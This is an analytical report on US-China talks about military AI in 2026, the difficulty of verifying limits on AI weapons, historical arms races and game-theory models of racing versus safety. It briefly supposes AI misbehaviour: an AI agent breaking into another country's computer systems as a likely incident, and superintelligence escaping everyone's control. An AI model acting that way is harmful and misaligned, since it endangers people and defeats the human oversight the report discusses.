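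Later that month, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced another round for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. He said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

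On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No public account of the November round seems to have appeared. Beijing says it wants the talks to continue but regards the UN as the main place to make AI rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

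The broadest military promise came from the Shenzhen meeting. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also put it more narrowly in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

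Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn distinguish among deciding to start an operation, choosing targets during it, and using a particular weapon. Bessent's narrower version of the agreement covers only the decision to start. It would allow a president to order an invasion personally and then send in thousands of drones that choose their own targets.

Neither the United States nor China put their agreement on human control of military AI into a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Xi's published remark about human control was about AI in general. Trump, Xi and Putin approved a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day, and China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)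 carries the full text. They repeated that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration also covers fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, but it does not mention AI.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

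### Why a limit on software is hard to check

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. The two governments would struggle to verify compliance even if both wanted to.

Limits on missiles are much easier to verify than limits on AI. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors stationed at a missile factory in each country also checked what came out, and satellites photographed the bases. To cheat on a useful scale, a government would have had to build, test, move and store large missiles without being detected.

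A limit on autonomous weapons restricts how they behave, which a software update can change without leaving a visible trace. Inspectors would need to see the software, but armed forces have good reason to refuse, because a rival who learns how a weapon recognises tanks can learn to disguise its own. Even full access might not be enough, because a neural network consists of millions of numbers or more, and engineers cannot reliably tell from them what it will do in untested conditions.

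Researchers have therefore proposed partial checks. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armed forces keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. They would also compute a short digital fingerprint from each record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. If another country later questioned a strike, inspectors could request the record and check it against the fingerprint. This would expose later tampering, but not a record that was false from the start or a strike that nobody recorded. It would also work best for weapons that stay in contact with an operator, but one of the main reasons for giving weapons autonomy is that jamming can cut that contact.

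Other proposals restrict things that outsiders can see or count. Governments could limit the size, number or armament of unmanned weapons, regardless of their software. That would be easier to verify, but it would also restrict remotely piloted drones, on which both Russia and Ukraine now depend. Tracking the advanced chips in data centres could help reveal the training of very large AI models, but it would reveal little about weapons, because a drone's software is usually narrow and can run on a small commercial computer.

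Robin Geiss, the director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. He has suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and would like the United States and China to discuss it (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Outsiders would need to be able to detect when a country crosses a threshold, or the moratorium would be as hard to verify as a ban.

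Rules for encounters between forces would be easier to enforce. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how warships should behave when they met. Two navies could, for example, agree how far their unmanned vessels must stay from the other side's ships. Each could check compliance with its own radar, without inspecting any software.

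## Earlier arms races and secret weapons programmes

A government that cannot inspect its rivals' weapons has to guess at them, and governments have both overestimated and underestimated them. The United States twice rushed to build weapons before rivals who were much further behind than it feared. It also spent years unable to prove that the Soviet Union was running a vast, illegal germ-weapons programme.

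Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl tell the first two stories in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They call these build-ups "mistaken sprints" and warn that alarm about an "AI gap" with China could set off another. They accept that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little harm.

### The German atomic bomb

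In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped draft, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was interested. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter and Germany did start a uranium project. Most of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb mainly wanted to stop the Nazis from being the only ones to have it.

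In June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists involved thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers elsewhere. That summer the United States set up its own bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. By 1944 it was taking 0.4 per cent of American economic output, according to Belfield and Ruhl.

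The Allies had no good evidence of Germany's lack of progress towards an atomic bomb until late 1944, when a scientific intelligence team went through captured papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left around then because he saw no further reason for the work. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August.

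Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to recommend the project in 1942, given how little they knew, and blame the poor intelligence. They also argue that the American effort, prompted by fear of a German programme that never got far, sped up the Soviet effort by giving Soviet spies something to steal. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely copied an American design.

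### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence soon predicted that Moscow could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting about his rockets. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time, recalled in a 2017 memoir that he and other experts believed they were in a desperate race. They thought a Soviet lead would allow Moscow to blackmail other countries or destroy American forces in a surprise attack.

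Ellsberg, whom Belfield and Ruhl quote, says that a 1961 intelligence estimate found four Soviet missiles, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 puts the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which is still smaller than the American force.

The analysts were wrong partly because American spy planes had photographed only some of the places where missiles might be. Army and Navy intelligence officers doubted the high figures, but their superiors paid little attention. The Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figures. Satellite photographs, which the United States began to collect in August 1960, largely settled the question.

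During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy promised to close the missile gap with the Soviet Union. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after his officials knew that no gap existed. Like the atomic bomb programme, the missile build-up continued after the fear that had prompted it was gone. By the time better intelligence arrived, each programme had staff, contractors and political supporters, and officials had found other reasons to continue.

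A mistaken belief that a rival leads in AI could last longer than belief in the missile gap did, because satellites cannot photograph software. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI specialist Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fake an advance in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals might then spend heavily trying to match technology that never worked.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

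The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspectors. Soviet leaders expanded their programme anyway. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines, and used it to hide much of the work. Its scientists developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy director before he emigrated to the United States in 1992, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. Other accounts also describe tens of thousands of staff.

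American satellites photographed suspicious buildings in the 1970s, but a plant for anthrax weapons can look much like one for vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. The evidence of a weapons programme became hard to dismiss only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

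This case, which Belfield and Ruhl do not discuss, counts against drawing a general rule from their examples. An official who dismissed the reports about Sverdlovsk in 1980 as alarmism would have been wrong. Two famous false alarms cannot show how often such fears are mistaken, because that would take a list of all serious suspicions, including the ones that proved correct. Belfield and Ruhl's advice to gather more intelligence and weigh it soberly is still sound, but it has limits. In the Soviet case, analysts had satellite images and dozens of deaths as evidence, and they could not settle the matter for ten years.

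Even so, the case is a poor argument for racing. The United States had given up germ weapons in 1969 and did not need a plague bomb to deter a Soviet one, since it had nuclear weapons. Vaccines, better detection and diplomatic pressure were more useful responses. Soviet officials also seem to have made the mistake that Belfield and Ruhl describe, as their programme rested partly on the false belief that the United States still had a secret one. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found that they had closed or turned to other work.

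Military AI resembles germ weapons more than missiles in that the same staff and equipment can do civilian or military work. But an accident, a defector and a president's admission exposed the secret Soviet germ weapons programme. No comparable evidence has surfaced to support the claim that billions are being spent secretly on AI weapons.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether arms races make war more likely. One view is that two well-armed rivals will deter each other. The opposing view is that a build-up increases mistrust and strengthens the politicians who favour force.

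In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers, in which at least one side threatened force. For each dispute, he estimated how fast each country's military spending had been rising beforehand and multiplied the two rates. A high score was supposed to mean that both had been arming quickly. By this measure, 28 disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of them became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

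Critics objected to the index and to the way Wallace counted wars. Multiplying the growth rates can give a high score when only one country is arming. Ignoring Wallace's smoothing, two countries that each increase spending by 12 per cent a year would score 144, as would a pair with increases of 36 and 4 per cent. Wallace also split large wars into pairs of countries, so a war of three powers against two could count as up to six wars, all with much the same cause. Miller (2025), a political scientist who uses the dispute to teach statistics, writes that most of the support for Wallace's finding came from the two world wars.

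Diehl (1983), in a paper also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to repeat the work with disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He counted a race only if spending on both sides had grown faster than a set rate, and he kept each dispute whole. Of the 12 disputes that followed a race, 3 became wars (25 per cent), compared with 10 of the other 74 (about 14 per cent). (Miller's table has 3 of 13 and 9 of 73, apparently because two numbers were swapped. Only the figures above match the percentages in Diehl's abstract.) Diehl concluded that races and war had no apparent relationship. With only 12 disputes after a race, though, his test could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and one more war would have raised the rate to 33 per cent.

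The result also depended on how long a build-up had to last. In a reanalysis by Mike Horn, 9 of 15 races lasting six years ended in war, compared with 6 of 13 lasting twelve. James Morrow describes the reanalysis in a 1989 article, which the blog post *Literature Review* (2011) quotes.

Susan Sample then tested the rival definitions against the rival lists of disputes in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997). Whichever combination she used, disputes were more likely to become wars after a race. Removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one test, which used Diehl's definition, 53 disputes followed a race. If races had no effect, about 6 of those disputes would be expected to become wars, but 14 did. A gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000.

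All these studies began with disputes, so they left out any race that had prevented a dispute from starting and could not test deterrence fairly. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by first listing arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, the opposite of what deterrence theory predicts. Miller's test, which applies their approach to newer data, gives a similar result, though he warns that he is still adjusting his measure of build-ups.

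| Study | Disputes after a race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample (one of several tests) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Apart from Wallace's, the studies' results differ less than the debate over them suggests. Between a fifth and a quarter of disputes that followed an arms race became wars, roughly two to three times the rate for other disputes. Most arms races in these samples did not end in war. Most wars also began without a preceding arms race, including nine out of ten in Miller's data.

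The link between arms races and war may not be causal. Two countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm first, so hostility could produce both the race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether the connection was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for hostility with a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate steps. They still found the link, but no model can fully measure how much two governments expect to fight.

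These figures are an uncertain guide to AI because the studies measured growth in whole military budgets, mostly before computers mattered in war, and many of the disputes predate nuclear weapons. The studies support treating a general US-Chinese build-up as a warning sign, but they cannot show whether buying software has the same effect as buying battleships.

### Does military AI count as an arms race?

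Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thinks AI competition is not an arms race, at least as Wallace defined the term. Wallace's definition required military spending to grow abnormally fast in two or more states at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. The states also had to be roughly equal in strength and closely concerned with each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 or 5 per cent a year, after inflation, to be normal. In an arms race, growth exceeded 10 per cent and sometimes reached 20 or 25.

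Scharre accepts that the United States and China are arguably comparable rivals, but he thinks they fail the spending test. He cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Private companies invest far more, but mostly in things other than weapons. Like Horowitz, he regards AI as a general-purpose technology, and he considers adopting such a technology ordinary modernisation, even when a country has a rival in mind.

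Scharre's evidence does not quite match Wallace's test, which measured how fast total military spending was growing. Scharre cites AI's share of that spending in a single year. A small programme can double every year and still be a small share of the budget. Total spending can also jump for reasons unrelated to AI, as Russia's did after it invaded Ukraine.

Taken alone, the 2026 figures on AI spending weaken Scharre's case but do not overturn it. The Pentagon's request for drones and autonomy quadrupled, an increase far above Wallace's threshold, but Congress looked unlikely to approve most of it. Even the full request was less than 4 per cent of the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted for defence. The value of China's published AI contracts rose by 12.5 per cent, just over the threshold, but that figure covers a single year.

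The United States and China also do not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race when measured by total approved military spending. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but too slow to count as a race. The administration's 2027 plan would raise American spending by roughly half, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

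Investment is also more widely spread than in earlier races. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that anyone could once see who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. Bego (2026), in a Chatham House paper, finds that investment in AI with both civilian and military uses is accelerating around the world and may allow smaller powers to catch up. This general rush to adopt the technology would probably continue if one of the three large powers dropped out.

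Other writers call the AI competition a race without setting a spending threshold. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write that arms race dynamics are already observable, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are exchanging military knowledge. Such exchanges can matter a great deal and cost very little, but they do not by themselves make an arms race. Nioutsikos, who studies the rivalry between Greece and Turkey, argues that whether countries are in an arms race depends on their motives, which are hard to measure.

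In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the armed force that learns to use the technology best will win. He still thinks the rivalry can do harm. In his 2021 article he prefers to call it a security dilemma, and he gives the example of the First World War, when Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared French research. Both armies suffered gas attacks, and neither gained much from using gas.

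Scharre worries that speed could work in the same way. If one force lets software decide faster than people can, its rival may feel obliged to do the same, and both could lose control of a battle without either gaining an advantage. He compares this to predators and prey evolving to run faster. Budgets would be a poor guide to such a race, because handing a decision to software that an army already owns may cost almost nothing. His point about spending is a good argument against claims of a vast AI build-up, but a dangerous competition could still happen on a small budget.

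### Haste and the Polaris warhead

The fears behind the missile gap also led the United States to field a faulty weapon. After Sputnik, the US Navy moved up the schedule for its Polaris missile by about three years, and the first submarine armed with it went on patrol in November 1960. The missile's warhead, the W47, was dangerous because an accident that set off the conventional explosive around its nuclear core at a single point might have started a nuclear explosion.

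The designers knew about the problem but could not test a safer core, because the United States and the Soviet Union had suspended nuclear tests in late 1958. Instead, they put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core to prevent a nuclear explosion. A small motor was supposed to pull the wire out when the crew armed the warhead, but the wire could become brittle in storage and then break or stick, leaving the warhead unable to explode properly. By the mid-1960s, officials had concluded that a large share of the warheads, by some accounts most of them, would have failed.

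In May 1962 the submarine Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead over the Pacific, and the warhead exploded as intended. That one success was weak evidence that hundreds of other warheads would work, particularly those that had spent longer in storage.

Rivalry explains why the Navy wanted the missile so soon, but it was only part of the cause. The pause in testing, which was meant to restrain the arms race, kept the designers from fixing the core. To make an accidental nuclear explosion less likely, they also accepted a device that made the warhead less reliable. As a result, the deterrent was much weaker than American leaders believed.

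Haste can be dangerous even without a foreign rival. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. In April 2000, while the aircraft was still in development, one crashed and killed 19 people after a descending rotor lost lift in its own disturbed air. Government auditors found that schedule pressure had led managers to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of this condition. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline.

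## Formal models of racing and safety

The Navy's rush to deploy the Polaris missile produced a worse warhead, which nobody wanted. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one explanation of how rivals who all dislike accidents can still cut safety. A model can show which assumptions lead to a race, and researchers can then compare those assumptions with real armed forces, but the model alone cannot show that any government behaves this way.

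### Testing fully or fielding early

In a simple model, two states each have a new AI weapon almost ready and must decide whether to test it fully or field it early. If both test, neither gains an advantage and each scores 0. If one fields early while its rival is still testing, it gains 4 points of military advantage and the rival loses 6. If both field early, neither gets ahead. Fielding early also leads to accidents, which lower the weapon owner's score by 2 points on average.

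| One state's score | Rival tests fully | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fully | 0 | −6 |
| Fields early | 2 | −2 |

Each state does better by fielding early, whatever its rival does. It scores 2 instead of 0 if the rival waits, and −2 instead of −6 if the rival also fields early. Both states therefore field early and lose 2 points each, though both would have scored 0 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

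Now suppose the penalty for accidents is 5 points. Fielding early then scores −1 against a rival that tests and −5 against one that doesn't, so each state does best by copying the other, which makes the game a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a state should test if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the penalty is below 4 points and a trust dilemma when it is between 4 and 6. Above 6, testing is best whatever the rival does.

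The difference matters for diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so a promise to test means little without a penalty for breaking it. In a trust dilemma, believable reassurance can be enough to get both sides to test.

Writers disagree about which game describes AI competition. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, presents limits on autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. In its scenario, a defence minister would accept rough parity under a verifiable limit, but most fears signing one while the rival quietly builds better drone swarms. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, says that people who want their country to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, also see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.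 The paper rejects that view, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is a trust dilemma. Their conclusion follows from the assumption that each state would rather see both hold back than win a race this dangerous. This is plausible for a technology that might escape everyone's control. It is harder to defend for an attack drone, whose faults might kill some of its owner's soldiers but would not threaten the country.

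In a trust dilemma, a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing will race as well. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. If they are right, American talk of a race could help persuade China to join one.

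### "Racing to the Precipice"

The two-by-two game allows only two choices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race in which each competitor chooses how much safety to give up. They wrote the model for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but said it could apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can easily make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

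The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or the harm it sees in a rival's victory. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain if it alone changes its choice. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

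The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. When the team wins a race that a rival would otherwise have won, it gains e if the system works, which happens with probability s. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.

The cut also has a cost. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain and the cost must be equal:

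se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety, since s cannot exceed 1. This matches the paper's result, which Armstrong and colleagues write as μ/(en), with a disaster probability of 1 − s.

These examples assume μ = 1. With two teams and e = 1, safety is 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Adding a third equally hostile team lowers safety to 1/3 and raises the chance of disaster to two-thirds. With two teams and e = 0.5, safety is 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, and there is no disaster. Three teams would need e to fall to 1/3 to be equally safe, which is one reason it matters whether Russia is a serious competitor.

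In the first case, if both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, each expects a payoff of 0.25, because it wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins. A team that cut its safety to 0.4 would win about 60 per cent of the time but expect only 0.238, and one that raised its safety to 0.6 would expect 0.243. Neither change would raise the team's expected payoff, so both stay at 0.5. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, but its expected payoff would have been 0.5, twice as high.

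These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and nobody can measure μ or e for a real government. The model's more useful results are that more rivals, more hostility and a greater reward for cutting corners all lower safety when capabilities are unknown.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about capabilities, so publishing military budgets would not necessarily calm a race.

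If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and one with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4. The weaker team seldom wins, so it risks little by cutting precautions. Stronger teams then have to take more risk to stay ahead of it.

If every team knows every capability, the danger depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. To overtake the leader, the second team has to set its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's safety, s. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, and losing (1 − e)s. The leader is secure only if losing is worth at least as much to the second team as winning, so the leader's safety can be no higher than Δ/e. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety falls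 to 0.1, and disaster follows nine times out of ten.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for the three cases above and for a fourth, in which skill matters more.

| Case | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, n = 2, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, n = 3, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| μ = 1, n = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
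| μ = 2, n = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on the case. It is safer between moderate rivals (third row), because a team that sees it is far behind stops trying to overtake. It is more dangerous between bitter rivals in a contest of skill (fourth row), because it reveals when the race is close.

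Complete ignorance is an odd assumption for an armed force, because it can at least test its own drones. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption for AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. For military AI, the realistic choice is between the last two columns, and the model does not support a general rule for publishing or concealing information.

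### How much a small lead is worth

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this certain win with a probability that depends on the gap between two states' scores and on a number, m, called decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1 and a 73 per cent chance at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

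A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to raise the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which assumes strong enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, openness reduces risk more by discouraging states that are far behind than it adds by revealing a close race. The finding that openness is dangerous therefore depends heavily on the assumption that small leads decide the outcome.

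They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, the work was becoming secret and American spending was about to soar. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the change without the model.

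They use the missile gap as an example of danger from private information. They argue that the United States believed it was behind and chose a risky strategy, which better information might have prevented. But their evidence is the number of missiles the United States built, and a large arsenal is not necessarily unsafe. The faulty Polaris warhead would have been a better example, because haste did affect safety in that case.

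In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but rival armed forces would both field their systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore extend the model so that the loser's precautions also affect safety. In the two-team case with μ = 1 and e = 1, and with no capability known, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if both sides' precautions matter equally. Each state then bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but controls only half of the danger.

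### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits long enough will master the technology and can then use it safely, but its rival may do so first.

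If the two states are very hostile and even the laggard's cruder technology has a fair chance of success, the laggard is the main source of danger, because it expects to lose unless it gambles. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the overall risk falls. This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a close race between known rivals is the most dangerous kind. The results differ because in that paper each team chooses once and safety only slows it down, whereas in this model knowledge makes a state both stronger and safer. When hostility is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

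Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and they use only the weaker version if the other catches up. On these numbers, cutting the powerful version's risk from 25 to 15 per cent would raise the overall chance of disaster from about 4 to 16 per cent, because the states would start deploying a version they had avoided as too dangerous.

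This result depends on states knowing the risks and choosing the least dangerous equilibrium available, so the exact figures mean little, but the mechanism is plausible. Stafford and colleagues note that major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly because they fear terrible mistakes. They add that partial progress on safety might persuade governments to field these weapons while serious risks remain.

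### When a catastrophe would hit everyone

Some recent models concern superintelligence or AGI, where the feared disaster is much larger than a weapon malfunction. They reach different conclusions about whether a bigger disaster would make states more careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleakest conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe would be. To see how this can happen, suppose a rival is about to deploy a system with a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of C for every country. A state that waits has an expected payoff of −0.15C. If it deploys first, at the same risk, and a safe victory is worth 1, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. Deploying first is better by 0.85 however large C is, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way. But this holds only if the state cannot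 change the overall risk. If its restraint would make a catastrophe less likely, a large enough C would lead it to wait.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes that second assumption. In its model, two states each choose either to race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or to pause and take every precaution. Both race if they fear defeat more than catastrophe, and both pause if they fear catastrophe enough. Between these extremes, either they face a trust dilemma or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Racing is more likely when the states are nearly equal, and a pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less of an advantage.

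The paper concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest, but acknowledges that the scope for one currently looks limited. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers' opinions about a technology that doesn't exist. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. None of this makes the mathematics wrong, but the policy conclusion depends on the model's assumption about how governments rank defeat against catastrophe.

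The effect of secrecy also depends on whether the race is repeated. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, because each has to be able to see that the other has slowed down. In the one-off race of Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance could be protective because nobody could tell when cutting corners would be worthwhile.

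### An unsafe weapon is often a bad weapon

All these models depend on a trade-off between safety and performance, but an unsafe weapon can also be an ineffective one. A drone that mistakes its own side's trucks for the enemy's is both unsafe and useless to the army that bought it. A targeting program that fails in snow, as early versions of Maven often did, wastes missiles and endangers civilians. A participant in LessWrong's *ai arms race* discussion similarly said of the original paper that developers need some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world.

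The model can account for this with a variable k, the performance a team loses for each unit of safety, which Armstrong and colleagues set at 1. Repeating their derivation with k left open gives s = μ/(kne). For two bitter rivals with μ = 1, halving k raises safety from 0.5 to 1, which eliminates the danger. If testing makes a weapon more effective, k is zero or negative, and a state has no competitive reason to skimp on safety.

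The original model also assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally, but a failed weapon may hurt mainly its owner and even help the enemy. If one team's failure is worth as much to its rival as the rival's own success, the same derivation gives a safety level of 0.75, up from 0.5 in the original model, where 1 is complete safety. A state is more careful when it alone suffers from its mistakes, but it still takes some risk to avoid losing as long as caution slows it down.

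In other models too, private harm does not remove the incentive to race. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that developers who ignore safety move faster and bear the risk themselves, but still finds that unsafe development can spread. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game with the same kind of private risk to compare language models with people. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results held when only the deploying state was harmed. They mention the American air force's rapid move from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people. An armed force at war may knowingly accept losses on that scale if it thinks slower modernisation would lead to greater losses.

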